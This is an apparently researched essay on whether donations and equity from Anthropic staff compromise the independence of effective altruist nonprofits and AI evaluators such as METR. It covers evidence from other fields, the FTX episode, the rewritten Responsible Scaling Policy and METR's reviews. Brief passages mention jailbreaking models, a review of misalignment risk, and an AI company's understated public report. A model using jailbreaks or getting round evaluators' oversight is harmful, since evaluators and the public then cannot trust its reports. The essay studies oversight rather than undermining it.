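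Several Anthropic employees have been unusually frank about their own position. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the grantmaker to help design Claude's character. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but accepted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. A reader asked why he was taking shares at all, arguing that anyone whose work might show that a model was unsafe to deploy should not stand to lose a fortune by finding that out.

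Carlsmith agreed in his reply that the conflict was real, since employees who choose safety over commercial success would lose money, perhaps a great deal if the company dropped out of the race to build advanced AI. He was accepting the shares for now, partly because of what he could donate and partly for ordinary reasons such as financial security and family. He said he might give them up later, but pointed out that refusing them would not remove every such pressure, because an employee without shares can still worry about a salary.

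The same post is evidence that a future shareholder can speak bluntly. Carlsmith wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself.

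The employee who made a binding pledge of half their shares was firmer, saying that their equity did not affect their decisions much. They could not remember ever thinking about their shares when they argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money. Others replied that people may not notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be doubtful, and listed influences they considered strong, including their friends, their secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know. They thought that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could easily shape someone's views on these questions ten times as much as owning shares.

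This employee said their own shares hardly changed their incentives, because their colleagues owned vastly more stock and would donate it to much the same causes. Even without the shares, they said, they would have "99% as much" altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed, and they thought most of their readers were in a similar position. If so, giving up the shares would do little to make the employee impartial. The argument also applies, perhaps more widely than the employee intended, to an evaluator or a journalist who owns no shares but hopes that Anthropic's staff will fund the causes they care about. The reader who first raised the movement's conflict of interest in 2025 had already made the same point as a warning.

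A third employee, who joined in 2021, wrote down conditions under which they would quit, some of them before starting the job. The conditions included severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The employee also resolved not to let pay or pledged donations deter them from leaving or speaking out. Written conditions are better than a general intention to be brave because the employee can check later whether they have relaxed them. But this employee has not published the full list, and some of the conditions depend on their own judgement of events. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, a critic asked them what would count as a wilful violation if the rewrite did not.

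Some people have avoided the problem by refusing financial ties to Anthropic. One writer on AI risk turned down a chance to invest in the company, partly for fear of becoming biased towards it in thought and speech.

The employee with the binding pledge may be right that colleagues and friends influence beliefs more than shares do. The March 2026 essayist agrees that workplaces shape beliefs, and adds that mistaken beliefs can last in AI safety. If donors back the wrong malaria charity, someone can show the mistake by counting nets and deaths. The disasters that AI safety groups want to prevent have not happened, so the main measure of good work is expert opinion. Many of those experts work at AI companies or at organisations that the companies' employees may soon fund.

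A discussion under abrahamrowe's post showed how hard this sort of bias would be to demonstrate. Ben West said he knew of few convincing cases of people being corrupted by AI money, and that most of the examples he had heard involved people who had held unusual views from the start. Another commenter, calebp, replied that thoughtful people who had been corrupted would have thoughtful reasons for what they did, so West might be asking for evidence that would not exist even if corruption were common. West did not disagree, but thought this gave corruption too much weight as an explanation without any evidence for it. Good reasons are not a sign of bias, but since biased people can have them too, it is sensible to check the reasons more carefully when the person giving them has a lot to gain.

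### Lost credibility

Even if an organisation resists all of these pressures, outsiders may not believe that it has. The 2025 commenter predicted that an informed observer would expect effective altruists to prove that their proposals were free of Anthropic's influence. That is difficult in a fast-changing technical field, and rivals such as OpenAI would have good reason to keep raising the subject. The commenter already did not consider the movement a credible source on cryptocurrency or on Asana, the software company Moskovitz co-founded.

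By autumn 2026 this was happening to METR, even though it refuses AI companies' money. In September Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies with the access of an employee. Bass (2026) responded on X that METR was on Anthropic's payroll. He reasoned that Good Ventures had received Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and had paid for most of the network around METR. "Payroll" is wrong, because a foundation's grantees do not become employees of a company whose stock the foundation owns. But a reader who has never heard of Good Ventures is unlikely to work that out.

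More careful critics reached a similar conclusion. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) relied largely on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argued that financial auditors could not lawfully be that close to a client. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems. He found that all but a few belonged to a network that had grown with effective altruist money and in which the same people moved between funders, evaluators and companies.

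One of his examples was Guidelight, whose chief executive used to run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Steven Adler, another founder, bluntly questioned Anthropic's safety reputation in Nolan's article, which appeared on the same day as Bak-Coleman's post. Connections to effective altruist funders had evidently not made Adler timid, but a reader who knew only about those connections would have had no reason to expect that.

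In principle, outsiders should be sceptical when a group that hopes for money from Anthropic's staff says Anthropic's model is safe, and more trusting when it says the model is dangerous, because it is then speaking against its own interest. In practice, people often can't tell which claims serve the group's interest. One participant in the discussion under Carlsmith's post observed that many listeners think AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Bass goes further and treats warnings about AI as part of Anthropic's business model, which the same donors finance. Someone who believes that would consider a frightening report from METR no more independent than a comforting one.

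Refusing donations would therefore solve only part of the problem. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) illustrates this with a story about an evaluator called Andy. His sister runs the company he is evaluating, and partway through the evaluation she offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that a lukewarm report would lose him the job and any future invitation to evaluate the company, so he writes a favourable one. The story is a caricature, but a company really can offer jobs and access to people who would never take a donation from it.

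### When capture begins

The March 2026 essayist compares this to "Moloch", the writer Scott Alexander's name for situations in which competition produces results that none of the competitors want. The essayist admits that the comparison is loose, because effective altruists are cooperating with one another. A closer comparison is "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has gained influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Here, the industry's employees would gain influence over nonprofits by giving to them.

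People who share a belief often fund one another. The essayist proposes that this becomes capture when the funding weakens a group's capacity to report findings that threaten the funder, whether or not the group currently has any. The group would have this problem even if the funders were generous, the researchers honest and Anthropic's conduct excellent. The essayist illustrates the idea with a drug company that pays for the institute testing its products.

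An evaluator's capacity to criticize matters before it is needed, because an evaluator is most useful when it discovers something alarming, and it should not learn only then that it can't afford to publish. Anthropic accepts a version of this principle. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions apply regardless of the evaluator's past behaviour. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic acknowledged when announcing this arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better.

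As a definition of capture, though, the claim is too broad. Every nonprofit with a large donor is a little less able to upset that donor, so on a literal reading nearly every nonprofit is captured. The essayist also warns that a captured community would say it had no need to threaten its most powerful members because their aims were good. A community that was right about its members' aims would say the same thing, so saying this doesn't show whether a community is captured. The essayist does at least make some falsifiable predictions about funding, and says that government money and grants from foundations outside the movement could remove the problem.

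The claim is more useful as a question about how much an organisation could afford to lose. The invented group with the $5 million budget can answer it without waiting for bad news about Anthropic. If it has hired staff on the assumption that $2 million will come from Anthropic-linked donors, losing that money would mean cutting its spending by 40%. If it has kept its spending to the $3 million it receives from others, or has enough savings to cover the difference for a couple of years, it can publish what it likes and remain open. The question also applies to access. Gyges pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access to its systems whenever it chooses. No donor could replace that access.

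On this view, most groups that have not yet received a large gift from Anthropic's staff can still criticise the company. They may already be censoring themselves, but they could start speaking freely without closing a programme or dismissing anyone. That changes once they take on salaries and leases that only the new donors can pay for. Pollard reported that some nonprofits are preparing to expand before the money arrives. They may therefore come to depend on these donors before receiving anything from them.

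## Evidence of donor influence from other fields and from FTX

### Corporate gifts and comments on US regulations

Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it must publish a draft and consider comments from the public. Companies and nonprofits send comments, and officials may give more weight to those from nonprofits because nonprofits have no profits at stake. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) uses these comments to test whether nonprofits echo the companies that fund them. It matches comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax filings of foundations linked to large American companies. The data cover 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received money from at least one of the foundations.

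One of their examples is Bank of America, which gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that helps poor and minority families get housing and credit. A year later, both commented on a rule that would make mortgage lenders keep 5% of the risk on loans they sold, and argued for wider exemptions. The researchers don't accuse either of deception. Greenlining may well have held this view already, because strict rules can stop poor families from getting mortgages.

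Prior agreement of this kind makes influence hard to measure. A drug company and the health charities it funds would comment on health rules even without the donations. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years. If the two commented on the same rule more often just after a gift than at other times, their long-standing shared interests could not explain the increase.

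In an average year, the chance that a given company and nonprofit commented on the same rule was 0.175%. The chance was higher if the company had given to the nonprofit in that year or the year before, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the comparison:

| What the comparison allows for | Increase (percentage points) | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| The year only | 1.167 | 667% |
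| The year, and how active each company and nonprofit usually is | 0.727 | 415% |
| The year, and how each pair usually behaves | 0.133 | 76% |
| How each pair usually behaves, and how active each side was that year | 0.080 | 46% |

Comparing each pair of company and nonprofit only with itself over time removes almost nine-tenths of the original association. Companies seem mostly to fund nonprofits that already work on the same issues. Someone who noticed only that the groups Anthropic-linked donors favour tend to agree with Anthropic could therefore greatly overestimate the donations' effect.

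The remaining increase is large, and its timing suggests the gifts had an effect. Under the strictest comparison, gifts made in the year after a comment did not predict shared commenting. If a company and a nonprofit had simply become interested in the same subject at about the same time, later gifts should have predicted shared commenting too.

The evidence that gifts changed the content of comments is weaker. The researchers measured how much distinctive vocabulary two comments shared. After a recent gift, a company's and a nonprofit's comments were more similar than usual by 6.1% of a standard deviation, a small difference that was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The researchers also measured how negative the comments were, in case comments with similar wording expressed opposite opinions. They found no sign of that, nor any sign that a gift brought the nonprofit's tone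 closer to the company's.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. In the first, "comments-for-sale", nonprofits change what they say in return for money. In the second, "comments facilitation", a company finds a nonprofit that already agrees with it and pays for the nonprofit to be heard, which resembles donor selection. They find the precise targeting this would require less plausible but cannot rule it out, and they call their evidence "circumstantial". In an earlier working paper, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) went further and concluded that companies used grants "to induce" favourable comments.

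Officials could be misled in both cases because they may assume the company and the nonprofit are commenting independently. The agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment when a recent grantee of the company had also commented.

These results apply better to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns, than to its employees' donations, because the researchers could not trace executives' personal gifts and had to leave them out. Company foundations may also give more strategically than individuals do, although *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), a companion study, estimated that only 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. Research and policy groups, the closest match to the organisations that watch Anthropic, seemed less responsive to gifts than other nonprofits,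 but the difference was marginally significant at best.

The study also compares comments that nonprofits made, so it does not directly measure the main worry about Anthropic, which is that nonprofits might withhold criticism. The researchers thought some of their results might help rule out companies paying experts "hush money", but this evidence is indirect.

Their case histories come closer to it. Save the Children dropped its campaign for taxes on sugary drinks in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009. In other cases, donors punished criticism. The coal company Peabody stopped giving to the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, after the branch criticised fossil fuels to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Philip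 Morris's funding for the Young Women's Christian Association ended after the association signed a letter criticising tobacco marketing.

Several of these stories became public through lawsuits, leaks and investigations by journalists or campaigners. They show that some donors penalise critics, but not how often this happens.

### Industry-funded medical research

Medical researchers have studied the effects of funding for longer. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

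Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment), so poor methods did not explain the gap. The reviewers concluded that these checks miss an industry bias. It could enter earlier, for example when a company chooses a weak rival product for comparison. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials they expect to succeed, which would produce part of the gap without anyone distorting a result.

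Across six of the papers, conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. This is a smaller finding, but it may be the most useful one for evaluators of AI models. An evaluator could likewise test a model properly and publish every number but still write too favorable a summary, and a reader who checked only the methods would find nothing wrong.

The comparison is also loose because a drug company often designs or runs the study it pays for, and its sales depend on the result. An Anthropic engineer who gives $50,000 to a research nonprofit usually controls neither the test nor the report. Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that arrangement is much closer to an industry-sponsored trial.

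### Google and New America

A dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, shows that a donor's influence can be hard to establish even when the emails are public. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who ran New America's Open Markets programme on monopolies, praised the fine in a statement of about 150 words. Google and Eric Schmidt's family foundation had given New America $21 million over the years, according to The Intercept (2017). Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company at the time and later invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

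Within days, New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. She dismissed him on 30 August, the day the *New York Times* reported the dispute.

Lynn's team blamed Google. According to Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), Lynn's colleague Sarah Miller said Slaughter had told him that Schmidt would withdraw his funding from the whole think tank unless the team left. Miller's account is third-hand, since she heard of Schmidt's reported threat from Lynn, who heard of it from Slaughter.

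Google denied that Schmidt had threatened the funding or played any role in the decision. It also said its 2017 funding had not changed, but this is consistent with both accounts, because Slaughter had already told the team to leave. Its spokesperson would not deny that Schmidt was displeased, but said that "displeasure and pressure are two totally different things", as quoted in The Intercept's *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google* (2017).

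In a statement published by New America (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". She said Lynn had repeatedly refused to meet the think tank's standards of openness and collegiality, and that Google had known Open Markets' views for years. According to Truthdig's *Google Critic Ousted From Google-Funded Think Tank*, she had earlier assured Lynn that what he wrote had played no part in her decision, but accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole".

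People who knew the think tank disagreed too. Its board hired a consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people. Cohen (2018) reported in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* that most of the employees he spoke to felt confident in New America's independence and did not attribute Lynn's departure to pressure from a funder. But 25 current and former fellows had written to the board with concerns about Google's role, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Do-Not-Think Tank*. Slaughter later described the matter as a personnel issue. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* included a sceptical reply asking why, in that case, she had not fired Lynn and kept his team. New America answered that it had wanted to keep the programme together as an independent organisation.

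Emails from a year earlier are more revealing than the argument over the ultimatum. In June 2016 Open Markets was about to hold a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren would attack monopolies. Slaughter told Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and urged him to "just THINK" about how he was putting other people's funding at risk. Lynn replied that the think tank did not normally warn companies about its events. But he had himself discouraged Warren's original plan to give the speech at New America's annual conference, because it might cause discomfort at a high level.

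Whatever Schmidt said in 2017, both of them were already planning around how a donor might react. Slaughter was also worried about money New America did not yet have, which makes the case relevant to nonprofits waiting for Anthropic's staff to give. Her worry was understandable because the think tank had no endowment and, according to Cohen, privately forecast going into 2017 that its net assets would fall by $11 million.

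The pressure on Lynn came through his colleagues, whose programmes had nothing to do with monopolies but might lose funding because of him. A researcher at a nonprofit with several programmes could face the same problem if she criticised Anthropic, even if her own work had a secure grant from another donor.

Franklin Foer, a fellow at New America, described milder caution. He said the think tank had distanced itself from his book criticising big technology companies, asking for a "balanced" panel at his New York event. After the row over Lynn, he said, it began promoting the book to repair its reputation. Foer knew about some of the internal discussions only second-hand. New America disputed his account and pointed out that it had funded the writing of the book.

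Schmidt had far more power over New America than an ordinary Anthropic employee will have over a nonprofit. He was a founding board member, he and Google had given millions, and he could take a complaint straight to the chief executive. One of Anthropic's seven co-founders could have similar power over a group they supported. But Lynn and his team continued their criticism after the dispute as the independent Open Markets Institute.

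### What effective altruists held back about FTX

Effective altruism had its own experience with a very rich donor in 2022. One participant in the online discussion of *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) estimated that the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's main grantmaking vehicle, awarded about $150 million to $200 million before his exchange collapsed that November. Some of the larger grants went to bioscience firms with no clear link to the movement.

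Effective altruists openly discussed the effects of the money in at least seven popular posts between March and May 2022. One warned that it would attract grifters, and another that lavish spending could distort people's thinking. The posts were mostly about how the money affected its recipients. Nathan Young, who wrote one of them, later recalled that an essay from that spring by the philosopher Will MacAskill had not addressed whether the money had been ethically obtained. Fear of offending Bankman-Fried might explain such an omission, but so might ignorance, because hardly anyone outside his circle knew about the fraud.

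Abraham Rowe says that about six months before FTX collapsed, he drafted but never published a post criticizing the campaign of Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for Congress in Oregon. A political fund financed by Bankman-Fried had spent about $10 million supporting Flynn. Rowe believed the effort was badly thought out and that a single negative news story could ruin the effective altruism movement's reputation. He also saw a decline in the movement's values and was close to leaving.

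Rowe later regretted not publishing his draft, and in 2026 he gave that regret as his reason for writing about Anthropic's money. He does not say what stopped him in 2022 or mention fear of losing a grant. He remembers that other people raised concerns but that the general excitement drowned them out, and he ended his draft by admitting that he was scared and did not know what to do. His account is good evidence that a criticism went unpublished, but much weaker evidence that money was the reason.

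Other people kept quiet for reasons that were only partly about money, or not about it at all. A volunteer who had donated the maximum to Flynn's primary campaign listed several worries, such as his unpopularity with local voters, only after he lost. The volunteer had kept quiet mainly because the press might pick up the criticism and hurt his chances, but had also assumed that other effective altruists had a good reason for saying so little. Another Flynn supporter, however, remembered people who opposed donating to him as being quite loud.

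Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and posts as habryka, had concerns about FTX but did not share them widely, which he calls "one of the worst mistakes of my career". He says he was intimidated by the burden of making accusations. When a community expects critics to wait another week or show their drafts to the people they are criticising, each request sounds reasonable, but together they prevent most criticism from appearing. A critic of Anthropic could face these burdens even if nobody there had pledged any shares.

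Young gives the most direct testimony about a donor's power. In the same 2025 discussion, he wrote that he had talked to Bankman-Fried and, even after the crash, had not wanted to insult him in case Bankman-Fried regained his influence. He said this sometimes made him too cautious, and that at other times trying to avoid caution made him reckless. He was recalling his feelings some years later and does not name any criticism he withheld.

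Unlike Anthropic's money, FTX's came mostly from one man and had already reached many groups, so an organisation that offended Bankman-Fried could lose its largest funder at once. But Young was still cautious after the crash, when Bankman-Fried had nothing left to give, so Young could only have been allowing for the chance that Bankman-Fried would be rich and powerful again.

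## Public criticism of Anthropic from within effective altruism

Effective altruists have criticised Anthropic far more openly than they criticised Sam Bankman-Fried before his exchange collapsed. They have accused the company of breaking promises to its early supporters, playing down its ties to their movement, lobbying against safety laws and speeding up the technology that its founders set out to make safe. The harshest criticisms come from individuals posting online, and the best documented from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026.

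### Candour, promises and the founders' record

In 2025 someone using a throwaway account objected to the *Wired* article in which Daniela Amodei distanced herself from effective altruism and Amanda Askell said it was "not a theme of the organization". The writer listed public facts that suggested otherwise. Dario Amodei had signed the Giving What We Can pledge, written a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and lived in a group house with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano. The writer didn't mind whether the Amodeis called themselves effective altruists, but thought it dishonest to suggest that there were no strong ties, and so trusted Anthropic less to be honest when more was at stake.

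The post received 283 points from readers' votes and 88 comments. An Anthropic employee replied that the quotations gave a fairly misleading picture of the company. They sympathised with anyone who had had a journalist search their past statements for hypocrisy, but said Anthropic's communications should be less evasive. The employee also said that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic came from people associated with effective altruism. Others defended the company by citing its safety research and the founders' pledge. Several readers objected when one commenter quoted a wedding website as evidence. A person who hires for effective altruist organisations added that some candidates turn down senior jobs because they don't want forum users scrutinising their private lives.

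Another writer made a much broader case, arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. The writer urged the company's staff to decide in advance what evidence would make them leave. The writer's main charge is that Dario Amodei led early supporters to believe Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Early investors Dustin Moskovitz and FTX's Nishad Singh came away with that impression. The pseudonymous writer Gwern did too, after speaking to Amodei in October 2022, and understood that Anthropic would release only second-best models to the public. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic itself said pushed the frontier.

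When someone raised this with several Anthropic employees at a social event, they said that holding back might once have been the company's practice but had never been an explicit commitment. Recollections of private conversations are poor evidence of exact words, and Amodei may have sincerely described a plan in 2022 that his listeners took as a promise. But the three accounts agree closely, and two come from investors, who stood to make money if Anthropic competed at the frontier. Amodei probably said something close to what they remember.

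The same writer accused Anthropic of working to weaken safety bills in California and New York while claiming to favour strong oversight, and of using severance agreements that secretly barred departing staff from disparaging it. Some of the evidence comes from unnamed people, so outsiders can't check it. The writer marked one claim about lobbying as speculative because it lacked a second source. Anthropic's later donations to Public First Action fit the essay's account less well. One reader who largely agreed with the essay called it very thorough and said a lot of the conduct felt "shady".

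Another essay goes back to before Anthropic existed and calls its leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". At OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote a January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as their size, training data and computing power increase. Citing a book by the journalist Karen Hao, the essayist writes that Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 with all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, while some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually.

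Amodei's circle did this because they thought that someone else would soon build such models anyway, and that careful researchers who got there first would have time to make them safe. The essayist disputes that anyone else was about to build them. According to Hao, Google's leaders and Chinese companies did not commit large sums until ChatGPT had shown that the models would sell. The essayist guesses that OpenAI made a product like ChatGPT arrive at least a few years earlier than it otherwise would have. The charge depends heavily on that guess, because if competitors were only months behind, the founders did much less harm by going first.

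The essayist admits that the analysis is not balanced, and omits Anthropic's technical safety research on the grounds that it counts for little. Readers who value that research will judge the founders more kindly. Still, Anthropic could not answer this charge by changing a policy, and the charge would apply even if the company had kept all its promises.

### The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy

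Anthropic gave its critics a much more concrete grievance on 24 February 2026, when a new version of its RSP took effect. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities, and the new one dropped that commitment. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company argued that less responsible developers would take the lead if it slowed down alone. Anthropic also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission could trigger a pause.

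In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), speaking for himself and not for the company, took "significant responsibility" for the change, which he had been pushing for since February 2025. His main practical objection to the old requirements was that Anthropic could not have met them. Most people understood them to mean that the company would have to protect sufficiently capable models from theft by state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought such models might arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equivalent.

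Karnofsky also thought a pause by one company would probably achieve little. He argued that a developer may spend a long time unable either to show that its model is safe or to convince anyone else that it is dangerous. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected that if Anthropic stopped work in such a situation, other developers would see an opportunity and the public would think the company deluded.

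Karnofsky's remaining argument is about bias and closely resembles the worry about donations. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have severely damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed one, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The new policy replaces the threat of a pause with a list of goals, called a roadmap, and regular risk reports. He expected staff to find it easier to write honestly about risk when an unwelcome conclusion would do the company less damage.

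Oliver Habryka replied beneath Karnofsky's post. He appreciated the post and said that Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent over the years, but he complained about others. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times, he wrote, that the RSP bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast, and that he should hold it to the policy's thresholds. The text had always allowed revisions, but people who predicted that Anthropic would use that freedom were often dismissed or insulted. He therefore considered the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

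Habryka cited a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". In 2026, Hubinger defended his reply, saying that he had been answering a complaint about the wording, and that the wording was clear. He added that he had always said policies like the RSP would work mainly by leading to regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. Habryka responded by comparing Anthropic to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them, in which case the clear wording of the old policy would not comfort the users.

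Part of the dispute concerned predictions, and Habryka's have proved more accurate. He had told people for years that no company could realistically secure its models against state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change its requirement to do so before having to meet it. Employees told him to defer to the company's head of security. Karnofsky has since conceded that there was no plausible path to meeting the requirement. Habryka thinks the false assurance also did damage outside the company. Some people, he says, supported a race against China because they believed Anthropic could stop China from stealing its models.

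Habryka's argument is weaker when he judges the old policy's results. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help). Habryka estimated that someone could still jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of effort, which is a trivial delay for anyone serious about building a biological weapon. He added that he had spent perhaps five hours thinking about the subject and might be wrong.

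Karnofsky and Habryka disagree less about the facts than their exchange might suggest. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he wants people to judge the new policy on its merits, without presuming that a company does wrong by loosening a commitment. Habryka asks what Anthropic gained from the assurances while they lasted. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz similarly asked how far the company had benefited from people who relied on its promises. The promise helped Anthropic recruit staff and reassure sceptics for more than two years, even though the company never had to make any sacrifice to keep it.

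### METR's reviews

METR's criticism is narrower and has had more visible effects. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report where the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim.

Anthropic had drawn on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed with it because of other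 evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR wrote a second version of the review to cover corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and advised readers to rely on the original. Otherwise, a company that can fix its report before the criticism appears may leave the public thinking that nothing was wrong.

METR later carried out a much larger investigation of the acceleration that Anthropic had overlooked in February. Between 12 August and 29 October, it placed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time researchers in the company, interviewed employees about fifteen times, and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) noted that METR took no payment for this, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

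METR estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One of METR's main measurements uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 that score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

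METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

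This finding is ambiguous as a criticism of Anthropic, because people who fear that AI is moving too fast would read it as a warning, while an investor might see it as a reason to buy shares. METR published it on 5 November, thirteen days before the company priced its shares, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported it to a general audience the same day.

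In a less favorable companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the company's August report had understated how much AI was accelerating its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the two versions of the report that METR had seen. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the company's central estimate was only just below two, and it thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

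Anthropic can fairly say that its public statement matched its best guess, and it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not have known that the figure was within a few per cent of the limit Anthropic said it had not reached, or that the company was unsure which side of the limit it was on. Karnofsky had hoped that risk reports would be more candid once nobody had to fear a pause. The public version of the August report is an early test of that hope and does not support it.

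METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that by her reading Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones.

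METR tends to criticise Anthropic's reasoning and then accept its conclusion, which may recall the industry-sponsored medical studies whose conclusions were more favourable than their results. The May review doesn't fit that comparison well, because METR says plainly in the summary that the evidence was inadequate and explains what other evidence changed its mind. The November review is harder to judge from outside, because METR had seen a lot of data that its readers have not.

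Anthropic's control over what METR writes varies by engagement. In September, METR (2026) assessed the new model Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and they adjusted some wording in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions. For the November documents, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR had the right to tell readers that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. That right made the later argument over the redactions possible.

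### Reactions before and after the listing

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), praised Anthropic for letting METR in at all. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. He also wanted Congress to see the full version and endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

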